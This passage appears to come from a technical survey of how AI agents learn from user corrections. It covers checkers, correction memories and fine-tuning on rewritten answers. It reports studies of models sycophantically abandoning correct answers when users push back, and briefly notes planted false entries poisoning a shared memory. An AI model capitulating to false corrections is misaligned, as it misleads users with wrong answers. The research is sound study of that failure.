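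Lee measured both error rates on multiple-choice knowledge questions with small open models. After every answer, right or wrong, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then dropped a share *k* of its right answers and repaired a share *c* of its wrong ones. Challenging every answer raises accuracy only if the model's original accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Real users don't challenge every answer, but by the same reasoning, letting the model reconsider after a single objection helps on average only if the probability that the objection is justified is above *k*/(*c* + *k*).

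The table gives that threshold for three of Lee's tests and for the two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026).

| Model | Dropped right answers | Repaired wrong answers | Chance of being justified needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, replies up to 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, replies up to 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | 24% |
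| OLMo-2 7B, replies up to 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | 37% |
| Small Qwen model | 41.8% | 12.5% | 77% |
| Small Llama model | 43.1% | 14.0% | 75% |

In the example with 97% accuracy, 27% of objections were justified. That is just enough for Qwen3-4B when it can write a full reply, and too low for every other row. At 90% accuracy, 57% were justified, which is enough for all three of Lee's tests but would still make the last two models worse. The two papers used different questions and wordings, so differences between the models aren't the only reason their results differ. The effect of reply length is more reliable because Lee used the same questions both times. Qwen3-4B repaired more than three times as many errors when it could write a full reply, so a checker shouldn't have to give its verdict in one sentence.

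Training a model to resist false corrections can make it reject true ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that older open models had answered wrongly. A simulated user gave the right answer but said they were unsure. After fine-tuning on examples in which a model resists the user, the models accepted only 27.4 to 46.7% of these corrections. With the paper's own method, which trains models to reason about the user's claim, they accepted 64.8 to 79.6%.

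Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off in many, but not all, of their tests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep right answers when users named a wrong one. On a fact-verification test, the trained model accepted false corrections 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its own errors 53.7 points less often when given good evidence. On PopQA, the same kind of training reduced acceptance of false corrections by 41.9 points and increased justified corrections by 9.6. PopQA is closer to the question about Australia's capital, so the trade-off may be avoidable for questions like that one, but a developer would have to measure both rates to find out.

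How a correction is presented also affects whether the checker accepts it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave models two conflicting answers to the same question. The models were more likely to accept the challenging answer when it came as a user's follow-up than when both answers appeared side by side. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to accept it, even when the conclusion was wrong. The models tested are now old, but the remedy is easy to try. The system can open a new conversation and ask, for example, whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, without revealing which answer came from the user.

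The checker should also be asked directly whether the correction is true. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements in five languages. Most of the models challenged a statement less often when a student or professor wanted reading material about it than when the prompt asked whether it was true. Only 65.3% of replies to the requests for reading material contained any challenge. Telling a model that the user won't see its answer seems to help little. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would read the reply, the user's false claim influenced them about as much as before.

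*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another option, in which the agent records its checkable claims and its confidence before it reads the user's reply. This gives it a baseline that the objection can't influence. But if the agent was confident about Sydney, the record will contain that error. A new conversation with the same model has the same limitation, and only outside evidence can supply a fact the model lacks.

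### When the checker itself is wrong

People choose the checker's rules and can get them wrong. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more general version of this point in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. He argues that nobody can write a loss function, the formula whose value training tries to reduce, that captures exactly what people want. A system that optimises an imperfect formula hard enough will exploit its flaws. The usual response is to let the system learn from people what they want. But people make mistakes, so Demski concludes that no piece of feedback should count as absolute.

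One partial remedy is to let people say how sure they are. A user might be 80% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the system can give that correction less weight than one the user is certain of. This helps with occasional slips but not with systematic errors, because people who share a misconception can all be very sure of it. For systematic errors, Demski wants feedback that the system can reinterpret later, when it has learned more about what people mean and what mistakes they make.

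Suppose several users reply "Sydney? Really?" and a program records these replies as questions. An annotator explains that they are objections, so the program changes its records. But the annotator's explanation is also feedback and may be wrong, since some of those users may only have been surprised. Advice about when to trust the annotator may also be wrong, and so on without end. People can comment on only a few of these levels, so Demski wants the system to apply what it learns at one level to the others and to keep every level open to correction.

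A fixed checker breaks that last condition. Demski notes that the easiest design puts a separate level in charge of the rest of the system, but then nothing oversees that level. For example, if a rule accepts any correction that a certain website supports, and the website is out of date, the same errors will get through for as long as the rule stands. A user can't fix this by complaining about the website, because the system can only check the complaint against the website.

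A fixed checker can even distort the calculation at the start of this section, because a developer would estimate *h* and *f* from past objections and rely on the checker to identify which were justified. If the agent with 97% accuracy is paired with a checker that confirms every justified objection but also half of the unjustified ones, the checker's records will show that 64% of objections were justified, when the true share is 27%. If the developer uses those records to decide how far to trust the next objection, the data will seem to support the checker's leniency.

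Demski's essay sets out requirements rather than a working system, and a question-answering agent may not need an endless series of levels. People may also be poor judges of abstract rules for interpreting feedback, even when they can easily judge whether Canberra is a capital. A more modest version would store each original message with the evidence and rule behind the decision to accept or reject it. Human reviewers would then recheck a random sample, and their findings could change the rule and reopen earlier decisions. The sample should include rejected corrections, because checking only accepted ones would miss true corrections that were wrongly rejected.

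## Keeping corrections in a memory the agent consults

Once a checker has accepted the correction "the capital is Canberra", the developer can save it as text instead of changing the model's weights. The system then adds the correction to the prompt when someone asks a similar question.

### From one conversation to the next

Each entry in a correction memory has a key, which the system searches, and a value, which it adds to the prompt. For the Australia example, the key could be the question the agent got wrong, "What is the capital of Australia?" The value could be "The capital of Australia is Canberra; Sydney is the largest city." The value has to name the country because the user's own words, "the capital is Canberra", would be ambiguous outside the original conversation. The system should also record the correction's sender, time, supporting evidence, and scope.

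A week later, another user asks, "Which city is Australia's capital?" The wording is new, so the system needs a measure of similarity. One common method, BM25, ranks entries by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Another uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

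cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. If the closest key scores above a threshold, the system adds the value stored with that key to the prompt, alongside the question. The model then answers Canberra instead of Sydney, although its weights haven't changed.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the new question scores 0.94 (all the scores here are invented). "What is the capital of Austria?" differs from the key by only a few letters and might score 0.91, which would give a sentence about Canberra to a model that was about to answer Vienna. "Where does Australia's parliament sit?" might score 0.75 and retrieve nothing. A higher threshold would stop the question about Austria from retrieving the sentence about Canberra, but would miss more questions about Australia.

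In another made-up example, 1,000 questions include 50 that the agent would get wrong on its own but that have a helpful entry in the memory. With a strict threshold, the system finds 25 of those entries and adds an irrelevant entry to 95 other questions. If every helpful entry fixes an answer and one in ten irrelevant entries spoils an answer, the memory fixes 25 answers and spoils about 10. With a looser threshold, the system might find 40 helpful entries but add irrelevant ones to 380 questions, fixing 40 answers and spoiling 38.

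### Three early systems

In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) stored clarifications of questions that OpenAI's GPT-3 had misunderstood. In one example, a user asks for a word similar to "good" and the model answers "wood", which only sounds similar. The researchers had prompted the model to state how it understood each question, so a user who didn't know a right answer could still object that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning". The system saved the question as the key and the clarification as the value, then added the clarification to later questions of the same form, such as a request for a word similar to "surprised". The prompt also contained worked examples of how to use a clarification.

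Without a memory of corrections, GPT-3 correctly interpreted 37% of simulated users' questions about synonyms, homophones and the like. This rose to 80% when the prompt held as many recent corrections as would fit, and to 98% when the system retrieved the relevant one. On word-unscrambling puzzles, filling the prompt worked as well as retrieval (91% against 90%) but cost about three times as much.

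Madaan and colleagues generated the word questions from a small set of templates, so one clarification could help with many of them, while a correction like "Canberra" answers only one question. They also tested GPT-3 on 2,032 factual questions, with a simulated expert supplying the right answer whenever the model was wrong. Each prompt then included the eight stored questions most similar to the new one, with their answers. Accuracy rose as the memory filled. But a question about the language of Peru retrieved entries about the languages of Portugal and the European Union, which don't contain the answer. Such entries probably helped by showing what kind of answer was expected.

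*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that let users correct the beliefs behind its answers. TeachMe wrote a short chain of supporting statements for each possible answer, discarded chains containing a statement the model itself rated false, and chose the answer with the best-scoring chain. In one dialogue, it answered that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are magnetic metal. When the user replied that pennies are copper, TeachMe responded that magnets attract copper, which the user also rejected. The corrected facts went into the memory, and one later helped with a question about a copper pan.

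A simulated user gave TeachMe the key fact behind every training question it got wrong. For each new question, TeachMe retrieved up to five facts with BM25 and tried to build a chain from each. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on 500 new questions from OBQA, a set of science questions, and from 73.6% to 75.9% on 557 questions from another set, QuaRTz. However, the same model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it answered directly, without a chain or a memory, so TeachMe's advantage was only 1.8 points on each set.

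The memory also introduced many errors. On OBQA it turned 74 wrong answers right, but the score rose by only 4.4 points, a net gain of 22 questions, which implies that about 52 right answers turned wrong. In a separate test with real users, TeachMe had correctly said that salmon breathe water with gills, then switched its answer to penguins after retrieving a fact about animals that navigate by magnetic patterns.

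Retrieval caused most of the remaining errors too. In a sample of 50, the necessary fact was missing from the memory in 12 cases, and in 27 it was there but the search didn't find it. When the search matched new questions against the stored facts, the right fact was among the top five results for 51.0% of questions. When it matched them against the questions that had prompted the corrections, as MemPrompt does, this fell to 36.6%. Two questions that depend on the same fact about magnets may have few words in common. This should matter less for a question about the capital of Australia, which uses nearly the same words as the fact.

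In the test with real users, eight colleagues of the researchers spent an average of 19 minutes correcting five answers. Accuracy on 26 related questions then rose from 38% to 55%. The test was favourable because all the questions depended on five facts that TeachMe had struggled with.

Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, used stored feedback to edit a model's finished outputs, which were plans rather than answers to questions. A model might write a plan for seeing an alligator at the zoo that allowed driving before getting into the car, and a user would comment, "Get in a car before driving." The researchers trained a separate corrector model to turn such general comments into specific edits, such as swapping two steps. Crowdworkers wrote comments and edits for model-generated plans, producing 1,542 examples, of which 843 were used for training.

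When the corrector received the right comment, 38% of its edits exactly matched the expected ones, compared with 3.5% for a model that saw only the faulty plan. The researchers estimated that about 70% of the corrector's edits were acceptable, including many that didn't match exactly. With irrelevant comments, exact matches fell to 3%. On 72 reworded plans, the corrector made 12 exact matches with comments from the memory, 16 with the right comment supplied directly, and 5 with no comment.

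### Learning while deployed

Current agents can write their own memory entries and decide when to search for them. In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. They work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. Their agent could search about 700 policy documents, and they ran it with and without a memory. A task counted as solved only if the agent left the bank's database in the correct final state.

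The researchers compared two levels of feedback, both given after the conversation ended. The first was a single bit indicating whether the agent had succeeded. After a success, the agent wrote a rule naming the action that had worked, but after a failure it could only write a warning about what to avoid, just as an agent told only that "Sydney" is wrong can learn only not to answer "Sydney". The second level added the verified sequence of correct actions after each failure, which the agent used to write a rule of the form "when the customer wants this, then do that".

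Each memory started empty, and the agent attempted every task four times. The researchers then froze the memories built from verified corrections and swapped them between the two models. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Memory | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Own, from one-bit outcomes | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Own, from verified corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
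| The other model's, from verified corrections | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The averages for an agent's own memory include the first attempts, when there was little or nothing useful to retrieve. With verified corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 successes on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Mistral Large also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without a memory, compared with only 5 with one-bit outcomes.

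A stored rule did not guarantee that the agent would get the task right again. With verified corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success on the next attempt 65% of the time. Without a memory, it still did so 61% of the time because some tasks were easy for it. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 83% of its successes, compared with 70% without a memory. The tasks stayed the same across the four attempts, though the simulated customer's wording could vary, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent would do better on different tasks. The researchers ran each condition only once.

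All the feedback in this study was correct by design, because the outcomes and corrections came from the benchmark's own records. The results therefore don't show how the memory performs when some corrections are wrong, such as when a customer changes Canberra to Sydney. The instructions also told the agent never to contradict or weaken a rule labelled as verified. This keeps a confused agent from changing a true rule, but it would also keep the agent from fixing a false one.

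### Storing a fact or a general rule

The memory can store the fact that a correction established or a broader rule drawn from it. Tablan and colleagues wanted exact details, and their software blocked any rule that omitted a decisive name or amount. The storage instructions in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) allow a lesson only if it remains useful without its specific names, values and answers. They would exclude "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and at most allow advice to check whether a question asks for the capital or the largest city. That may suit agents that carry out procedures, but a question-answering agent needs the answer itself, Canberra.

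General rules apply to more questions than single corrections do, so a wrong rule does more harm. One of the methods compared in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) creates or revises a rule from a single lesson. A game-playing agent in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) instead keeps only about twenty general rules, favours those that several cases support, and retrieves individual past cases alongside them. A question-answering agent could similarly store the correction about Canberra at once but wait for similar corrections about Turkey and Brazil before writing a rule about largest cities.

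Sorting corrections by error type may add little. In *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that, for an agent that writes database queries, retrieving corrections by error type was not reliably better than retrieving them without using error type. Corrections from the same database gave the most consistent benefit.

An entry can also state when it applies. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), another system for tasks such as database queries, saves each tested correction with the conditions for using it. For example, a search for people aged "at least 18" must include 18-year-olds, but a search for people "strictly above" 18 must exclude them, so applying a correction for one to the other would give wrong results. A separate selector chooses one entry or none. The Australia entry would apply only when the question asks for the capital.

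Even an entry from a very similar task can help with one step and cause a mistake at a later one. *ScopeMem* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent that had to look up a pharmacy and send its address to a friend. The agent recalled an earlier task, which helped it choose the right pharmacy from a list. Two steps later, the same entry led it to tap the first sharing option, which had been Messages in the earlier task but was now WhatsApp.

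### One user's memory or everyone's

A shared memory needs only one correction for a mistake that, with private memories, everyone who asks about Australia may have to correct. The results for exchanged memories in the table above show how much sharing can help, since each model gained from rules the other had written. But a shared memory spreads every false entry to all users, including any that someone has planted.

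Sharing a memory between users also raises problems of privacy and conflicting preferences. MemPrompt served one simulated user at a time, and its developers warned that in a larger system users might disagree or reveal personal information in their corrections. A sensible arrangement is to keep "Just give me the name" in the user's private memory and put "The capital of Australia is Canberra" in the shared one after a checker has confirmed it. Corrections that matter only to the current task belong in neither, and *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system that turns users' corrections into edits of stored entries, leaves them out.

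### Conflicting and outdated entries

A true entry can become false. In 2020, a user could correctly have told an agent that Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan, but the city has been called Astana again since 2022. Adding a new entry may not be enough if the old one remains in the memory.

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaving an outdated fact alongside its correction. They gave two small open models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. When one statement gave the current fact and the other three were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. All 50 wrong answers gave the outdated fact.

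In this test, the outdated statements often matched common knowledge and the current ones were invented, so the models' own knowledge may have caused some of the errors. That makes the result more relevant to a correction memory, whose entries also contradict what the model would otherwise say. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest retiring outdated memory entries, ranking them lower or marking them inactive, while keeping a record of where they came from.

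Some updates invalidate an entry without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and, months later, says they have broken a leg. An assistant that then plans a cycling commute has failed to connect the two statements. Across 400 such situations, the best system handled 55.2% of the test questions correctly, and systems often retrieved the new information without acting on it. Facts about the world can depend on each other in the same way. If a country moves its capital, entries about where its parliament and ministries sit may also need checking.

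Always using the newest entry works when a fact has changed, as with Astana, but it would also let a mistaken user replace Canberra with Sydney. A new entry that contradicts an old one should therefore go back to the checker, which has to decide whether the fact has changed or somebody is wrong. Both entries may also be right about different situations. Tablan and colleagues had their agent merge such rules into one with a branch for each case, and name the rule it replaced. Separate entries for Canberra and Melbourne could become "Canberra today; before 1927, parliament met in Melbourne."

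### Deleting entries and replacing the model

A reviewer can read an entry, see who wrote it and delete it, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. An entry's influence is harder to remove when the system builds new entries from old ones. The memory system in *Learning on the Job* merges repeated lessons into existing entries and derives new ones from groups of related lessons. If a user's false claim has contributed to a general rule, deleting the original claim leaves the rule in place. To remove both, the system has to record which entries each rule came from.

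The exchange between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that developers could also keep the stored corrections when they switch models.

But the corrections help only when the system retrieves them. If the search misses the entry or the developer switches the memory off, the agent says Sydney again. Every question also needs a search, and every retrieved entry lengthens the prompt. Madaan and colleagues expected developers to use a memory between rounds of retraining, which might be a week or several months apart, and then to train the next version of the model on the stored corrections. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) found that, on science problems, a memory of past attempts and lessons helped more when it guided training than when it only appeared in the prompt.

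## Fine-tuning on answers rewritten after a correction

To make the agent answer "Canberra" without a memory of the correction, the developer has to change its weights. The correction is poor training text because fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce what it trains on. If trained on the user's reply, the agent would learn to answer a question about Australia's capital with "No, Sydney is the largest city; the capital is Canberra." The developer first needs an answer that takes the correction into account, which the agent can often write itself.

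### From a correction to a training example

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) is the best-known version of this idea. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, applied it to summaries, and Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, applied it to computer programs. For the Australia question, it would work like this:

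1. The agent makes a first attempt, "Sydney".
2. A person writes a correction.
3. A model reads the question, the first attempt and the correction, and writes several second attempts, or rewrites.
4. A selection step picks the rewrite that best follows the correction.
5. Fine-tuning makes the agent more likely to give that rewrite when it sees only the question.

The last step minimises −log *p*(rewrite | question). For a hypothetical agent that gives Canberra a probability of 10%, this loss is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.5.

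The training prompt leaves out the first attempt and the correction because the next user will supply neither. If the correction were in the prompt, the agent could copy "Canberra" from it and would mostly learn to copy. Song and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their model's second attempts improved but its first attempts hardly did.

The model wrote the new answer with the correction in its prompt, so the text may reflect a correction that the training prompt leaves out. "You're right, I'm sorry, it's Canberra" is a sensible reply to the user who complained, but a strange one to somebody asking for the first time. *FBOS-RL* (2026) criticises imitation methods for ignoring this change of prompt, which biases the training updates.

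### What the selection step checks

Scheurer and colleagues generated five rewrites of each summary and asked a language model whether each one incorporated the correction. The score was the probability of "yes" as a share of the two possible replies:

*R* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

They averaged this over five wordings of the question and kept the rewrite with the highest score. Human raters preferred it to a randomly chosen rewrite 56% of the time. Picking the longest rewrite did better, at 65%, probably because 77% of the corrections were about how well the summary covered the post.

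Many of the selected rewrites still had the original fault. Crowdworkers judged that 57.4% of them addressed the most important point in the correction, compared with 49.6% of randomly chosen rewrites and 30.8% of rewrites made without a correction.

Even a perfect score on this test would only mean that the rewrite follows the correction, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the agent correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital and a user objects that it is Melbourne. If four of the five rewrites change the answer to Melbourne and one keeps Canberra, the selection step will discard the right answer. The mathematical argument for ILF doesn't cover this case, because it assumes high-quality human feedback in reducing a reward-weighted objective to imitation of the best rewrite.

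Programs are easier to check than factual answers. Chen and colleagues kept a rewritten program only if it passed unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program that followed a mistaken correction would usually fail these tests. Factual questions rarely come with such tests, so a checker has to approve the correction before the rewriting starts.

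### Results on summaries and programs

Annotators corrected 5,000 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected rewrites. Raters compared its summaries of 698 new posts with human-written ones and preferred the model's summary 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% after training on human-written summaries and 27.3% after training on the uncorrected machine summaries. In a second round of ratings, the figures were 36.0% after training on rewrites and 35.4% after training on human-written summaries, so any advantage over human-written training text is small.

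The same team also trained a version to write the correction before the rewrite, in case stating the fault first would help, but it scored only 26.1% in the second round. Another method, which didn't train the summariser, generated 64 summaries of each post and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model had been trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. This method scored 45.1%. Combining it with the model trained on rewrites raised the score to 50.8%, about level with the human writers, but requires generating 64 summaries for every new post.

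This project also measured how long each kind of feedback takes. On average, annotators spent 62 seconds choosing between two summaries, 183 seconds writing a correction and 196 seconds writing a whole summary, so for texts this short, a correction took 13 seconds less than a new summary.

Chen and colleagues worked with far fewer examples. They used a small code-writing model, CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, and beginner-level Python tasks. Annotators corrected one faulty program for each task that the model had failed in all 30 attempts. The researchers used 44 of these tasks to train a second copy of the model to apply corrections. This copy produced at least one working rewrite for 78 of another 128 tasks, and those 78 programs became the training set. The table shows how the original model did on 100 test tasks after fine-tuning on different programs for the same training tasks.

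| Programs used for fine-tuning | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions from the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| Human rewrites | 33% | 68% |
| Model rewrites after human corrections | 36% | 68% |
| Corrections and rewrites both by InstructGPT (an OpenAI model) | 25% | 59% |

The reference solutions were correct, yet training on them lowered the share of tasks solved in one try. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns more easily from programs close to what it would write itself. Scheurer and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to the rewrites than to the human-written summaries. The model's rewrites should therefore be better training data than human-written answers when answers are long, but they lose this advantage when the answer is one word, since the agent and a human expert would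 both write "Canberra".

The InstructGPT result is out of date as evidence about feedback from models. InstructGPT often wrote irrelevant comments such as "Great job!" about broken programs, which current models would seldom do.

### Corrected answers to factual questions

*Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback* (Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the Australia example, although people rather than a model rewrote the answers. In one case, a model had answered that the actor who voiced the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* was still alive. An annotator changed the answer to say that Robin Williams died in 2014, labelled the mistake a factual error and described it in a sentence.

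The researchers collected 1,565 such items for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and 796 for Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They fine-tuned Llama 2 to give the corrected answer to each question and to name and describe the errors in the original answers. On about 200 new questions from each set, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 74.7% for Sports Understanding but only from 60.4% to 60.8% for StrategyQA.

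The sports questions mostly depend on one repeated step, matching a player to a sport. StrategyQA questions have less in common, and knowing when Robin Williams died helps with very few of them. This may explain the difference. If so, the correction about Canberra is like the StrategyQA corrections and would help with few other questions. Part of the sports gain may also come from practice with the task, because the untrained model saw only four worked examples.

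The written descriptions of errors did not measurably improve accuracy. Removing them changed accuracy from 61.6% to 61.1% on StrategyQA and from 75.5% to 79.5% on Sports Understanding. The corrected answers seem to account for most of the improvement, which supports training on the rewrite alone, as ILF does. All of these experiments tested models on new questions, and none retested the questions that had been corrected.

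### Written feedback for personalised answers

An answer can be accurate and still miss what a particular user wanted to know. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, Salemi and Zamani (2026) trained an agent on this problem using VAC, a method that replaces the usual numerical reward with written comments.

The dataset, LaMP-QA, has 24,333 training questions and 2,830 test questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with the user's earlier questions, a narrative in which the user explains what they want to know, and a list of points that the answer should cover. The agent sees the question and ten of the user's earlier questions, but never the narrative or the list.

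A second model, the feedback model, writes the comments, and it does see the narrative. Training repeats two stages. In the first, the feedback model writes 16 different comments on an answer, and the agent revises the answer separately for each one. A larger model then scores the revisions by how well they cover the listed points. The comment that led to the best revision becomes training text for the feedback model.

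In the second stage, the improved feedback model writes one comment on each of the agent's answers, and the agent uses it to revise the answer. Fine-tuning then teaches the agent to give the revised answer directly from the question and the earlier posts. Salemi and Zamani ran three rounds with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and most of the improvement came in the first two.

So the first stage still uses the numerical reward to select which comments the feedback model should imitate. The second stage adds every revision to the agent's training set, without selecting among them.

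The agent trained with written comments averaged 0.469 on the test questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent trained on the highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers, without comments, averaged 0.442. The untrained model scored 0.428 with the user's earlier posts and 0.416 without them. But on questions about the arts, the agent trained without comments did better than the one trained with them, scoring 0.358 against 0.345.

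The best competing method, which plans each answer before writing it, averaged 0.453. Two people compared it with VAC on 100 questions and preferred VAC on 44% of them and the planning method on 23%, with the rest tied. This makes it less likely that VAC had merely learned to get high marks from the automatic scorer, but the human judges also used the list of points.

A revision can address every point in the feedback and still be wrong. In an example from the training process, a user asked how to tell when turkey stock is done, and the feedback model suggested adding cooking times for different kinds of bones. The revised answer claimed that turkey bones take longer than beef bones, but gave six to eight hours for turkey and up to twelve for beef. This contradictory answer went into the agent's training set.

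No user reacted to an answer in this experiment either. The users wrote the narratives themselves, but did so when they wrote their questions, so the feedback model had to infer what each user would have complained about.

### Pairing the first attempt with the rewrite

ILF discards the first attempt once it has a good rewrite. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) kept both in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, labelling the first attempt "rejected" and the rewrite "preferred". They called the rewrites user-guided because they came from complaints and clarifications in real conversations with ChatGPT. The method is part of their framework, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction.

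Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For each pair, it minimises −log σ(β(Δ<sub>preferred</sub> − Δ<sub>rejected</sub>)). Each Δ is the change in an answer's log probability since training began, β is a constant the developer chooses, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log probability, so it can fall even when the right answer becomes less likely. In an invented example, the probability of Canberra falls from 10% to 8% and that of Sydney from 90% to 30%. The changes in log probability are −0.22 and −1.10, so the difference is +0.88 and the loss falls. But the agent now names some other city in 62% of its answers.

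Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with that model's own. The users' complaints were therefore about the replaced answers, and some may not have applied to the new ones. The training prompt also included a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations.

A judge model compared the Llama model's replies with ChatGPT's original replies to 100 other users, and preferred the Llama model's 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. Much of this gain didn't depend on what users had said. When the model regenerated its answers without seeing the complaint or the first attempt, training on the resulting pairs still raised the rate to 46.3%. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction-following, the two versions scored nearly the same, with 35.2% for the one that used the users' feedback and 34.7% for the one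 that didn't.

Filtering made a much bigger difference. The researchers discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the first attempt, along with other low-quality examples. Without these filters, the gain over the untrained model in the judge's comparisons was only 2.5 points. But scoring how well an answer suits the user doesn't replace checking its facts. If a false correction gets through, the pair has Melbourne as the preferred answer and Canberra as the rejected one, and DPO explicitly pushes the agent away from the correct answer.

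Jin and colleagues also tried feedback that only located the error. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems and had a simulated user point to the wrong step, with comments like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". After training on the resulting pairs, the model's average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8% on four reasoning tests, two of which covered scientific and general knowledge. They didn't train a version on solutions regenerated from scratch, so the result doesn't show how much the comments contributed.

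For long answers, each pair can focus on a single passage. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they disliked and explained why. The model rewrote those passages one at a time, from left to right, and each step produced a pair that differed mainly in the passage just rewritten. Training on these pairs worked better than training on pairs made from complete rewrites or from a choice between two separate answers.

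DPO beat plain fine-tuning on the rewrites in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but Salemi and Zamani found that fine-tuning was as good or better in all but one case, the first round on arts questions. They suggest that the agent's first attempts had become so similar to the revisions that training the model to prefer the revisions distorted it. They also did not filter the revisions, so some of the "preferred" answers may have been no better than the originals.

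### Limits of training on rewrites

All of these methods need a model that can use a correction to improve its answer. When Scheurer and colleagues told GPT-3 models to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest did this exactly right 38.5% of the time, the second largest 8.2%, and the two smallest less than 2%. Chen and colleagues' model used corrections to repair only 2% of its failed programs before they trained it for that task, and 19% afterward.

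Current models are much more capable, but their revisions still depend on what the correction contains. In *RefineBench* (2025), leading reasoning models' scores changed by between −0.8% and +2.6% over five rounds of unaided revision, while feedback about what to fix helped substantially. A correction that doesn't name Canberra helps only if the agent already knows the capital.

Plain imitation learning can't use a failed rewrite. In the programming study, 50 of the 128 tasks produced no working rewrite and so added no training data. Chen and colleagues had paid an average of $23 per task for a correction and a human rewrite, so those 50 cost about $1,150. Rewrites failed more often when a correction covered more bugs, so the missing examples tended to be the harder errors. DPO could use a failed rewrite as the rejected answer, but would still need a good answer to pair with it.

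Training examples also become less useful as the agent learns. Once it has learned to say Canberra, it gains little from an example that corrects "Sydney", and it may be making new mistakes that no example covers. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) lists this mismatch between the errors in the training data and the model's own errors as a common weakness of fine-tuning for self-correction. Joshi and colleagues had this mismatch from the start, because Llama 2 was supposed to learn from mistakes that two older models had made.

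The evidence is mixed on whether collecting new corrections after each round of training solves this problem. Scheurer and colleagues ran three rounds with 100 corrections each and compared the result with a model trained on 300 rewrites from the first round. Raters preferred the three-round model 50.9% of the time, which is no better than chance. When they instead trained a fresh copy of GPT-3 on the rewrites from all three rounds together, raters preferred it 55.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model trained in stages had forgotten some of what it learned earlier. But the same comparison after two rounds showed no benefit.

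Each new round also needs new human work. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, an overview by the researchers behind ILF, notes that a reward model can keep scoring new answers after people have trained it once, while ILF needs a new correction for every answer it rewrites. A feedback model like the one in VAC removes the need for people to write these corrections, but it can't supply facts that neither it nor the user's narrative contains. If the feedback model and the answering model both give Sydney as the capital of Australia, the rewrite will repeat the error.

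## Using the corrected agent as its own teacher

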